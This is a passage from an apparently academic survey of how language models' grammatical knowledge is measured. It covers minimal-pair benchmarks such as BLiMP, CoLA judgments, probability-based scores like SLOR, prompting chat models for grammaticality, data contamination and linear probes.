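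The ratings also allow a comparison of how much human and model judgments vary with word choice, which pairs alone can't provide. Across eight sentences with the same structure but different words, human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average. The neural models' scores varied by 0.451 to 0.554, so their judgments depended more on the particular words. But the two-word model's scores, based on plain probability, varied by only 0.331, so stable scores don't prove grammatical knowledge either.

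### Pairs that speakers reject

A pair is a poor test if speakers don't prefer the sentence labeled acceptable. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, reviewed the human judgments that BLiMP's creators released for 348 pairs. In 19 of them, at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence. One is "James is pleasant to flee from" against "\*James is apt to flee from", which split the judges evenly. A model that agreed with most speakers would lose points on some of these pairs, though 19 out of 348 is a smaller share than the 11–13% of CoLA labels that most of the students disagreed with.

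More human judgments can largely solve this problem. Popa and colleagues had at least 50 native speakers of Romanian judge every pair in their handwritten set, and the majority chose the intended sentence in 487 of 488 grammatical contrasts. Collecting so many judgments takes a lot of work, so benchmark builders may be tempted to have language models check the pairs.

Tang and Qu tested how well this works, using models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The models agreed with the human majority on the better sentence in BLiMP's pairs about 94–95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose label people reject, while a single human judge caught 47%. A checker that nearly always agrees with the label will look accurate on a benchmark where most labels are right.

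The checkers' false alarms were a bigger problem. Tang and Qu had the checkers rate sentences from BLiMP and its Quebec French counterpart, then scored ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the open models were 18.9 points less accurate on the ones flagged by the main checker, Google's model. Deleting every pair it flagged would raise the open models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting as many pairs at random would not change them. In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred "copinages" to the English borrowing "plugs", but most checkers and most open models preferred "plugs".

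Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, though they didn't test this directly. A second experiment in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points. The models' ranking hardly changed, so this mainly weakens claims about how close models are to people. BLiMP relied on human judges, so it doesn't have this problem.

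Letting a language model write the pairs may have a similar effect. Popa and colleagues extended their Romanian set with 5,942 pairs that Claude Opus 5.5 helped write and human annotators approved. Two large multilingual models scored 82% on the handwritten pairs and 90–91% on the new ones, while the small models trained from scratch scored about the same on both. This is only weak evidence, because the new pairs may be easier for models that have seen more Romanian.

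### Where the disagreements with CoLA come from

Bazin and colleagues cite the objection that minimal pairs hold people to a higher standard than models, because people can judge a sentence without seeing a better or worse version of it. This doesn't make BLiMP's human score unfair, since the human judges also chose between two sentences, but it matters when comparing BLiMP with CoLA. In the polarity-item study, BERT was better at ranking pairs than at judging single sentences. The sentences and training were the same, so the gap comes entirely from the form of the question.

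BLiMP and CoLA also differ in their choice of sentences. Sixteen of BLiMP's 67 sets test agreement and nine test argument structure, while CoLA has few agreement errors and many sentences about argument structure. A model that handles agreement well but often misjudges which verbs take which objects will therefore look better on BLiMP. The LI-Adger results also suggest that the choice of sentences matters. Those pairs require no training either, but they come from linguists' examples, as CoLA's sentences do, and models do worse on them than on BLiMP's generated pairs.

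Training best explains why the CoLA and BLiMP results differ on argument structure. Warstadt and Bowman found that this was one of the stronger areas for classifiers trained on CoLA, whereas on BLiMP, GPT-2 was 12 points behind people and the LSTM beat the 5-gram model by barely one point. BLiMP's creators attribute the contrast to CoLA's many labeled examples of argument structure. The difference between models doesn't fully explain it, because BERT without fine-tuning was also ten points behind people in this category. The 2018 experiments support the training explanation, since the classifiers trained on CoLA beat the language model on the causative alternation but lost to it on agreement and wh-extraction.

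## Why a language model can rank pairs well and single sentences badly

A model can score well or badly on the same sentences, depending on whether researchers compare them in pairs or all together. Wang and colleagues made both comparisons on BLiMP, using six open models of one to nine billion parameters. The models gave the acceptable sentence the higher score in 75% to 80% of pairs, but their AUC over all the sentences was only 0.58 to 0.62, not far above guessing. The gap was widest on reflexives, as in "Many girls insulted themselves (\*herself)". The models got 98% or 99% of those pairs right, but their AUC was 0.65 to 0.69.

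Hu and colleagues argue that we should expect any good model of ordinary text, including one that has learned a lot of grammar, to rank pairs well and single sentences badly.

### Messages and errors

Their account starts from how sentences come about. A speaker has a message and puts it into words, usually following the rules of the language but occasionally making an error. The probability of a string s adds up all the ways it could have arisen:

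P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the speaker followed the rules and 0 if they made an error. P(m) is how likely a speaker is to express m, P(g | m) is how likely they are to do so without an error (g = 1) or with one (g = 0), and P(s | m, g) is how likely the resulting string is to be s.

Hu and colleagues simplify the mathematics by assuming that each message has exactly one grammatical string, and vice versa. In real language, different sentences can describe the same event, such as "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents." They therefore treat the choice of wording as part of the message, so these two sentences count as two messages. This means a message's probability depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and is lower if it requires rare words or a long sentence. A string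 is grammatical if it is the error-free form of some message, and ungrammatical if it can only come from an error.

They also assume that errors are rare and that the result usually stays close to what the speaker intended. If ε is the chance of an error, K is the number of different errors possible at each step, and d is the number of errors separating the string from the correct one, then

P(s | m, error) ≈ (1 − ε)/K × (ε/K)ᵈ⁻¹

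If speakers make errors in 1% of sentences and there are ten possible errors at each step, a particular version of the sentence with one error has about a thousandth of the message's probability, and one with two errors has about a millionth.

Their example uses the eight strings that combine "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". But people seldom talk about several moons, and GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "\*The moon emerge", which is one error away from a common message.

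By Hu and colleagues' definition, this pair is poorly matched, so GPT-2's ranking of it tells us little about the model's knowledge of grammar. The two strings are one edit apart, and Hu and colleagues count seven such pairs in the example as minimal. But their definition also requires the bad string to be very probably a failed attempt at the good string's message, and "\*The moon emerge" looks more like a failed attempt at "The moon emerges".

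### Why the message cancels out

In a well-matched pair, both sentences come from the same message. Errors are rare, so the good sentence has almost the full probability of the message. The bad sentence has that probability multiplied by the error rate and by a constant A, which depends on K and on how likely the other messages one error away are:

P(good) ≈ P(m)

P(bad) ≈ ε × A × P(m)

log P(good) − log P(bad) ≈ −log(ε × A)

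P(m) no longer appears in the last line, so the difference depends on the error and not on how likely the message was. This holds only if the error rate is about the same for all messages, which may not be true of a message that takes three nested clauses to express. The good sentence must also not be one error away from something people say far more often.

When the two sentences come from different messages, nothing cancels. The good sentence then has the higher probability only if

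log P(m of the good sentence) − log P(m of the bad sentence) > log ε − log K

The right-hand side is negative, so the good sentence can still rank higher when its message is somewhat less likely. But if the bad sentence's message is more likely by a factor greater than K/ε, the bad sentence ranks higher.

Here is a case with invented numbers, where an error always divides the probability by 1,000:

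| | Probability of the message | Good sentence | Bad sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Message B | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ |

The model ranks both pairs correctly, so its pair accuracy is 100%. But the bad version of A is ten times as probable as the good version of B. Of the four possible comparisons between a good and a bad sentence, the model gets three right, so its AUC is 0.75. No probability cut-off classifies all four sentences correctly, because any cut-off low enough to accept the good version of B also accepts the bad version of A.

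With more messages, the AUC depends on how widely the messages' probabilities vary. Suppose the logarithms of those probabilities follow a bell curve and an error still lowers a sentence's probability by a factor of 1,000. If the standard deviation is three powers of ten, the AUC is about 0.76. If it is ten powers of ten, the AUC falls to about 0.58, even though the model still ranks every pair correctly. Hu and colleagues show that the AUC for a pool of minimal pairs must be above 0.5, but it can be only slightly above. In a pool of unrelated sentences, it can fall below 0.5 if the bad sentences tend to express likelier messages.

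This also explains how a model can write almost flawless English even though its probabilities separate good sentences from bad ones poorly. A model that makes one error per thousand sentences will seem fluent to readers, and its error rate can stay that low even when the probabilities of its messages vary widely.

### Tests on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions of this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B for English, and Chinese versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B for Chinese.

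They predicted that the probabilities of the good and bad sentences would rise and fall together from pair to pair, because both depend on the message. If probability depended only on grammaticality, all bad sentences would have about the same tiny probability and there would be no correlation. They found a strong correlation in both languages. To measure how well matched each pair was, they used a separate network to turn the sentences into lists of numbers and calculated the distance between the lists. As they had predicted, the correlation generally weakened as the distance grew.

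Checking whether the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are correlated is not a very demanding test. The sentences share nearly all their words, so almost any language model would show this correlation, including one that only counts how frequent the words are.

A riskier prediction is that larger drops in human ratings should go with larger drops in log-probability. If the two sentences in a pair share a message, both differences should mostly reflect the error. The ratings came from earlier studies in which people judged single sentences on a seven-point scale. The English pairs were from *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook.

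Hu and colleagues first removed the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most. One of the removed pairs put "\*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence" with a sentence about falling apples. Among the remaining pairs, the two differences were correlated in both languages. The correlation weakened in English for pairs that were less alike in meaning, but it did not clearly do so in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs may not have varied enough in how well they matched, or that the network measuring the match may have been worse in Chinese.

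CoLA comes in only for the prediction that probability will separate pooled sentences poorly, since it has no pairs. Hu and colleagues combined CoLA's 8,551 training sentences with BLiMP and three other English sources, and tried five ways of turning probabilities into scores. The models ranked about 80% of minimal pairs correctly, but the AUC for the pooled sentences never exceeded 0.75. (It is a coincidence that the invented example gives the same number.)

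Wang and colleagues report an AUC between 0.62 and 0.70 on CoLA for their six models. They scored each sentence by its average log-probability per token, which partly adjusts for sentence length. On SyntaxGym, a smaller collection of controlled sentences, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56.

CoLA's AUC is higher than BLiMP's, which is a little surprising because BLiMP's pooled pairs have matched messages and should therefore be easier to separate. This may be because the program that generates BLiMP fills templates with more or less random words, which produces some very unlikely messages. CoLA's bad sentences may also express less likely messages than its good ones, for instance when a verb clashes in meaning with its object. In that case, some of the 0.62 to 0.70 AUC would reflect plausibility rather than grammar.

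The account also implies that better models should be better at separating acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, because they assign less probability to errors and implausible messages. But in Wang and colleagues' results, Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters have almost the same AUC on both CoLA and BLiMP. However, their pair accuracy on BLiMP is also about the same, so the larger model may be no better at these contrasts.

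On the Russian corpus RuCoLA, four of the models scored between 0.44 and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The bad sentences may express likelier messages than the good ones, since many of them come from translation and paraphrase models, which tend to produce probable text. But Wang and colleagues list only 57.6% of RuCoLA's sentences as grammatical, while the published shares for its two parts imply about 72%, so some of the labels they used may be wrong.

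### Correcting for length and rare words

If differences between messages are the problem, researchers can try to remove some of them from the score. The best-known correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed in 2012:

SLOR(s) = [log P_M(s) − log P_u(s)] / |s|

P_M(s) is the probability the model gives the sentence. P_u(s) is the sentence's unigram probability, the product of the overall frequencies of its tokens, and |s| is the number of tokens.

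Dividing by sentence length corrects for length. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long sentences have low probabilities however good they are. Subtracting the log-probability of the individual words corrects for rare words. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) illustrates this with two equally fluent sentences, one about France and the other about Tuvalu, which is a rarer word.

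Suppose that "France" makes up one word in 10,000 and "Tuvalu" one in 10 million. After "She moved to", a model might give "France" a probability of one in 100 and "Tuvalu" one in 100,000. The sentence about France is 1,000 times as probable as the one about Tuvalu. But each name is 100 times as probable in this context as it is overall, so the two sentences get the same SLOR score.

In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin tested SLOR and other measures against ratings they had collected online. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes SLOR as the most robust and successful of those measures, but *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR did not perform well with the models it tested. For CoLA, Warstadt and colleagues chose Word LogProb Min-1, which also adjusts for word frequency but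 rates a sentence by its lowest-scoring word.

In Hu and colleagues' pooled test, SLOR and the average log-probability per token consistently did better than the other three scores, but neither got above 0.75. Two of the weaker scores compare the sentence's probability with that of randomly chosen words but don't divide by length, and one of these is otherwise the same as SLOR. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from correcting for length. The comparison with random words, which corrects for word frequency, may have worked less well because Hu and colleagues didn't have the models' training text and had to estimate token frequencies from a sample of web pages.

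Subtracting the unigram term doesn't always help. If X is the model's log-probability and Y is the unigram log-probability, the variance of the corrected score before dividing by length is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The correction reduces the variance only if Var(Y) is less than twice the covariance of X and Y. This is likely in practice, because sentences that are long or full of rare words have low values of both. But if a test set had common words in all the good sentences and rare words in all the bad ones, the correction would remove a difference that helps separate them.

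SLOR also can't correct for a strange combination of ordinary words. Hu and colleagues show that it equals the average pointwise mutual information between each token and the text before it, which measures how much more likely the context makes the token. In Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the earlier words don't lead us to expect the later ones. A model that had not been trained on the sentence would presumably give it a low SLOR, though it is grammatical.

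### Do people need a comparison sentence?

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object to using pairs as evidence that models judge grammar as people do. They criticize an earlier article by Jennifer Hu and colleagues for replacing absolute judgments of single sentences with relative judgments of pairs. People can say that a sentence is bad without seeing a better version, so Leivada and colleagues argue that a model that needs the better version already differs from people.

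Some researchers argue that if probability reflects grammaticality, some cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. They looked for one in the probabilities from 13 models, and even the best cut-off got only 55% to 61% of sentences right.

*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) continues this argument with sentences that become less possible in steps. Some are merely odd, some contain an impossible concept such as "a glass of cold laptops", and some have reversed words, as in "John was craving a of glass water cold". The sentences with reversed words should get the lowest probabilities, because a reader can still work out what the laptop sentence means. But according to Wang and colleagues' summary of this and related work, probabilities often separate plausible from implausible sentences better than they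 separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones.

Hu and colleagues accept that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, but deny that this shows a lack of grammatical knowledge. They argue that probability also depends on how plausible a sentence's meaning is, so a grammatical sentence about a glass of cold laptops can easily be less probable than a scrambled sentence about water.

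They also argue more generally that no cut-off on raw probability could work. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so if an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a billion, at most a billion strings can be at least as probable. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones, and nearly all of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical string. This is true of any model that gives errors some probability, which a model must do to represent real text accurately. The argument rules out a cut-off on raw probability, but it relies on very long sentences and doesn't apply in the same way to scores that correct for length.

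Hu and colleagues think a fair test should suit what it is testing, and a language model is trained to predict text, not to classify sentences.

That answers the claim that poor separation proves ignorance of grammar, but much of the objection still holds. People can judge single sentences, and string probability doesn't provide such a judgment. Explaining why it doesn't fails to show that the judgment exists elsewhere in the model, though probes of the models' internal states do separate the sentences better than probability does.

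The account also makes it easy to excuse a model's mistakes, because someone can always say that the messages in a wrongly ranked pair weren't well matched. Hu and colleagues say this about the LI-Adger pairs, on which Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found models further from human performance than on BLiMP. The defense has some merit, since linguists' examples often differ in more than one respect, but it is fair only if researchers measure how well a pair is matched before they see how the model did. The distance between two lists of numbers is only a rough measure of that, and in Chinese it didn't clearly predict how closely models agreed with people.

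Leivada and colleagues probably overstate how well people manage without a comparison. Experiments by Sprouse and colleagues and by Juzek and Häussler suggest that ordinary speakers agree with linguists more often about contrasts than about single sentences. Speakers' ratings also form a continuum, which *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* presents as a problem for any grammar that simply divides strings into good and bad. Comparison therefore helps people too, but their judgments depend on it much less than judgments based on string probability do, since the average PhD student in the CoLA study matched the labels on 86% of single sentences.

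### What a classifier could learn from the labels

CoLA asks for a judgment on each sentence by itself, so differences between messages get in the way of using raw probability. A trained classifier has a way around this, because the labels can teach it to discount how likely the message is. In the invented example, this amounts to subtracting one logarithm from another:

| Sentence | log₁₀ P(sentence) | log₁₀ P(message) | Difference |
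|---|---|---|---|
| Good version of A | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Bad version of A | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Good version of B | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Bad version of B | −13 | −10 | −3 |

Any cut-off between −3 and 0 now classifies all four sentences correctly, and the AUC rises from 0.75 to 1. However, the classifier has learned nothing from the labels about which strings contain an error, because the model's probabilities already included the penalty for errors and the classifier only had to learn to remove something else from them.

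A real classifier doesn't receive the probability of the message, but it does receive the encoder's internal states, which contain a lot of information about how likely a sentence is. Wang and colleagues could predict 51% to 68% of the variance in sentences' average log-probability, depending on the model, from the state at the last token alone. Those figures are for the likelihood of the whole sentence, not of its message, but they suggest that a classifier would have some information for estimating the message's probability.

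If the scores of good and bad sentences follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to an MCC of about 0.27 at the best cut-off. That is close to the 0.25 that the LSTM language model reached on CoLA in 2018 and less than half of fine-tuned BERT's average of 0.58. The models and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but some of the gap between trained classifiers and string probability may come from discounting how likely a sentence's message is, rather than from grammar that BERT learned from CoLA's labels.

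The same idea helps explain why the LSTM language model did much better on the separate tests of word order, wh-extraction and subject-verb agreement than on CoLA. The sentences in those tests were short and similar, so what they described probably varied less in likelihood than in CoLA, and a single cut-off worked better.

Well-matched pairs can show what a classifier learned from its labels. Both sentences in a pair express the same message, so discounting the message's likelihood changes their scores equally and doesn't affect their ranking. A classifier that has learned only this discount should therefore do no better on such pairs than the language model it came from. If it does better, it must have learned something else, which could be grammar. Li and Kim instead fit their probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that relying on likelihood would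 give the wrong answers.

Researchers haven't applied the pair test to CoLA classifiers across a wide range of grammar. The 2018 test of the causative alternation is close to a pair test, and the trained classifiers beat the language model on it. Its sentences are short and simple, so discounting unlikely messages probably can't explain the whole difference.

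## Asking a chat model whether a sentence is grammatical

Researchers can ask a chat model, a language model further trained to answer questions, whether a single sentence is grammatical. A common wording is "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The answer is a judgment on that sentence, unlike a string probability.

Trouble with the question can look like ignorance of grammar, and so can a habit of giving the same reply whatever the sentence.

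### Eighty sentences and a bias toward "yes"

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 sentences were grammatical. The models, tested between November 2022 and February 2023, were ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3 for short). The sentences covered eight phenomena: agreement near a misleading noun, anaphora (words like "themselves"), center embedding, comparatives, unneeded extra pronouns, negative polarity items, adjective order, and adverb order. Each phenomenon had five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences. Each model judged every sentence ten times, for a total of 2,400 answers.

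| Model | Answered "yes" | Accuracy | Right on grammatical | Right on ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 49% |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82% | 32% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two because half the sentences are grammatical. davinci3 scored high on grammatical sentences only because it accepted nearly everything. The three models have similar MCCs, from 0.16 to 0.18, so they told grammatical and ungrammatical sentences apart about equally well, though they differed in how often they answered "yes". Agreement was the only phenomenon on which the models beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences.

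About one answer in five also differed from the model's previous answer to the same sentence. This inconsistency doesn't explain the errors, because when Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to a sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 75% to 85%.

They also put the same question to 80 native speakers, ten for each phenomenon. The speakers did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones, and their answers became more consistent as the question was repeated. Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned the rules. They anticipate the reply that the models may have misunderstood the question. They object that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no result could count against the claim that models have human-like language.

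### The same sentences in pairs

*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) retested the materials in two ways. First, it paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the feature being tested, and compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 assigned to the two sentences. Both models ranked all or nearly all of the pairs correctly on seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was center embedding, on which people had been right only 47.1% of the time.

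The probabilities also correlated with people's answers. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more often people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. Some correlation is inevitable because models and people both favor the grammatical sentences, so these figures are weaker evidence of fine-grained agreement than they look.

In their second test, Hu and colleagues again asked the models whether sentences were grammatical. Dentella and colleagues had let the models reply freely but had people press C for correct or N for not correct. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the C-or-N instruction too, the bias toward "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. But davinci3 still scored near chance, so the bias can't have been its main problem. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, matched the labels more often than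 people did.

Outscoring people on this test is weak evidence of better grammatical knowledge, as it is on CoLA, because speakers disagree with some of the labels. For instance, 43% of the participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the test labels ungrammatical.

In their reply, Leivada and colleagues point out that fewer than half of the sentences in the paired test came from the original study. They also quote one reply that Hu and colleagues wrongly counted as correct, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", but they quote no others, so it is unclear how common such replies were. Their main evidence is that classifying single sentences by probability, even with the best cut-off, was right only 60% of the time for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. This was about as accurate as asking the models, as Dentella and colleagues had done.

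The two sides' numbers are compatible. The older models ranked matched pairs well but judged single sentences badly, whether researchers asked them a question or applied a probability cut-off. If GPT-4's result holds up, the failure on single sentences was a limitation of those models rather than of language models in general.

### When asking works better than measuring

Hu and colleagues built on an earlier comparison by Hu and Levy, who tested six models, the smallest with 80 million parameters, on 735 minimal pairs from BLiMP and SyntaxGym. Hu and Levy tried three wordings of the question, asking both about one sentence at a time and about two side by side. Comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences nearly always gave the highest accuracy. The side-by-side question is the fairer comparison with this method, since both use two sentences. Models that beat chance did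 better on the side-by-side question than on the single-sentence one. Hu and Levy conclude that poor answers to such questions can't show that a model lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge.

None of their models was very large by later standards. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports that the gap between the two methods shrinks as models grow, and attributes the gap to the extra demands of answering a question. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found that the gap reverses in larger models. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 pairs. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when scored by the probabilities they assigned, and larger ones did better when asked.

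A model might answer correctly without using the knowledge that produces its probabilities. Song and colleagues compared each model's answers with its probabilities and found a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25. They used kappa because raw agreement is misleading when both methods are usually right. For example, two methods that are each right on 90% of pairs but make unrelated errors agree on 82% of pairs by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.

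Song and colleagues then looked for signs of introspection. If a model's answers drew on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start. The answers did not match the model's own probabilities any better. They conclude that the knowledge behind the answers is real but distinct from the knowledge behind the probabilities.

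Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that asking had a clear advantage over comparing probabilities in some models. He tested 17 models with up to 35 billion parameters on sentences whose truth depends on which word is stressed, with the stress marked by capitals, italics and the like. If Mary gave one book to her teacher, another to her friend and nothing else to anyone, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Comparing probabilities was more accurate than chance in every model and more accurate than asking in the small ones, but in the larger Gemma 4 models, asking the model to choose between the two sentences was far more accurate.

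Pasternak argues that the probabilities are noisy because models rarely write stressed words unprompted, whereas a question already contains the odd formatting for the model to read. To test this, he marked the stressed word by putting random symbols around it instead of capitalizing it. Accuracy fell for both methods, but proportionally more for probabilities. Both sentences in these pairs are grammatical, and only the context makes one of them wrong, so the result may not apply to CoLA. But many of CoLA's sentences are also unlike anything a model would normally write.

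Models again generally did worse when asked about one sentence at a time than when offered a choice between sentences. A bias toward "yes" can't explain this, because Pasternak counted an item as correct if the model leaned more toward "yes" for the good sentence than for the bad one, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out.

### Explaining the rule first

Chat models can often explain a rule that they then fail to apply. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, give an example with a polarity item:

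- Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes.
- \*A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second sentence. It had paraphrased both, and the paraphrases left out the detail that matters, whether "ever" is in the scope of "only".

Their remedy is to have a large model write a short explanation of the construction, then put it in front of the question. They tested this on contrasts that GPT-4o had found difficult in BLiMP and in similar Chinese and Russian benchmarks. The models always chose between two sentences, because early trials with single sentences had shown a bias toward "yes". The table gives average accuracy for three smaller models (GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku and a Llama model) and two larger ones (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet):

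| Prompt | English, smaller | English, larger | Three languages, smaller | Three languages, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 66.0% | 78.9% | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69.0% | 82.6% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Explanation | 73.6% | 91.0% | 84.8% | 95.2% |
| Explanation and reasoning | 84.5% | 94.0% | 90.4% | 96.2% |

In English, the explanation alone helped the larger models by 12 points and the smaller ones by 8, so the gap between them grew. The smaller models narrowed the gap only when they also reasoned step by step. Across the three languages, the explanation and step-by-step reasoning together cut the gap from 13.0 points to 5.8.

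GPT-4o averaged 90.2% on the English contrasts when given an explanation of the relevant construction, but 75.8% when given an explanation of an irrelevant one. It scored only 77.8% when given a "textbook" of all the explanations together, so it had trouble picking out the rule it needed.

These gains show that asking a plain question can understate what a model can do with a rule. They are weaker evidence about what the model had already learned, because the model that wrote the explanation was given sample pairs marked good and bad. The explanation therefore passed on some information from the labels, much as training on CoLA passes on information from its labels to a classifier.

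### Chat models on CoLA

Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, asked two chat models about each of CoLA's 527 in-domain development sentences. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" without explaining. Beauchemin and Khoury fine-tuned BERT and tested it on the same sentences, which allows a direct comparison:

| Model | Training on CoLA | Accuracy | MCC |
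|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | None | 69.3% | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 63.4% | about 0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 85.8% | about 0.68 |
| BERT, average of ten runs | 8,551 sentences | 83.6% | 0.639 |

The MCCs of the two chat models are estimated from the other scores that Yoon and colleagues report. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from July 2024, did about as well as fine-tuned BERT, and its lead of 0.04 is within the margin of error. It did so without fine-tuning on the 8,551 labeled examples, which gave BERT the advantage of training on the same publications that the test sentences came from. It scored below the 0.725 that Cherniavskii and colleagues reached with attention features.

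Neither chat model was biased toward "yes". GPT-4o-mini accepted about 66% of the sentences, slightly less than the share that is acceptable. Llama was biased toward "no" and rejected 45% of the acceptable sentences, so it did worse than a model that accepts everything.

Yoon and colleagues also had the models compare sentences in a tournament, using the Elo system from chess. Every sentence starts with a rating of around 1,000. In each round, the model picks the more acceptable of two sentences. The winner takes 16 points from the loser if their ratings were equal, and more if the lower-rated sentence won. After enough rounds, the ratings rank all the sentences by acceptability.

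The AUC of this ranking was 0.928 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.831 for Llama. With the best cut-off, which can only be found using labels, Llama's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 80.1%, so its "no" answers had obscured much of its ability to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Using string probabilities, Wang and colleagues' models, in the same size range as this Llama, reached at most 0.70 on CoLA. Asking about acceptability may work better because the model can then disregard how likely each sentence's message is.

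Comparable scores for large 2026 models are hard to find. *M-GATE (2026)* tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on grammar in many languages, but it is not a substitute for CoLA. GPT-4o-mini's score is therefore a poor guide to how well current models would do.

### Could the model have read the answers?

CoLA's training and development labels are public, and a chat model's training text may include them. It may also include the books and papers that the sentences came from, which mark unacceptable sentences with a star and usually explain why. Hiding CoLA's test labels keeps them out of the training text, but the model may still have seen the original judgments in those sources.

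Yoon and colleagues don't report checking for either. GPT-4o-mini's score of 85.8% is too low for a model that had memorized every label, but the model could still have memorized a few hundred.

CoLA offers some ways to check whether a model has seen its labeled files. A model that had memorized them should do better on the in-domain development sentences than on the in-domain test sentences, while one that had read the textbooks should have an advantage on both. The 1–2% of labels that CoLA's creators attribute to extraction errors could also help. A model that kept giving the wrong label where the software had lost a star would probably have seen the files, since neither grammar nor the original book supports that label.

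Testing models on new sentences avoids the problem. In a test of word prediction, Hu and Levy worried that models might have seen a set of sentences public since 2018, so they added 222 items from news articles published after the models' training data ended. Researchers could similarly write new sentences for the contrasts CoLA covers.

Some results are hard to explain by memorized labels. *For GPT-4 as with Humans (2025)* found that GPT-4's acceptability ratings for sentences with long-distance dependencies, such as questions about part of an embedded clause, depend on which parts of the corresponding plain sentences are the main point and which are background, as people's ratings do. Memorizing which sentences textbooks star as bad wouldn't teach a model this relationship between ratings of different sentences. However, this result covers only GPT-4 and one family of constructions, and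 it doesn't show how any chat model got its score on CoLA.

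## Linear probes trained on other data and tested on CoLA

Researchers can test a network's internal states on CoLA without training anything on CoLA's labels. In 2018, Warstadt and colleagues did this with classifiers trained to tell real sentences from fake ones, which reached MCCs of up to 0.302 on CoLA. But the encoder in those classifiers had also been trained on fake sentences. Wang and colleagues instead froze existing language models, trained only a linear probe on each to detect damaged sentences, and tested the probes on linguists' examples. Li and Kim did roughly the reverse, training probes on linguists' examples and testing them on BLiMP's generated pairs.

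Earlier studies often trained and tested probes on the same benchmark. For example, *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues) decoded BLiMP's labels from each layer of a network. A high score from such a probe raises the same doubt as one from a classifier trained on CoLA.

### Fifty thousand damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. A program then made a damaged copy of each sentence in one of three ways. Here is how that might look for "The committee approved the plan on Tuesday":

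- Inserting one to five random words: "\*The committee river approved the plan on Tuesday".
- Deleting one to five random words: "\*The approved the plan Tuesday".
- Shuffling five neighboring words: "\*The on plan committee the approved Tuesday".

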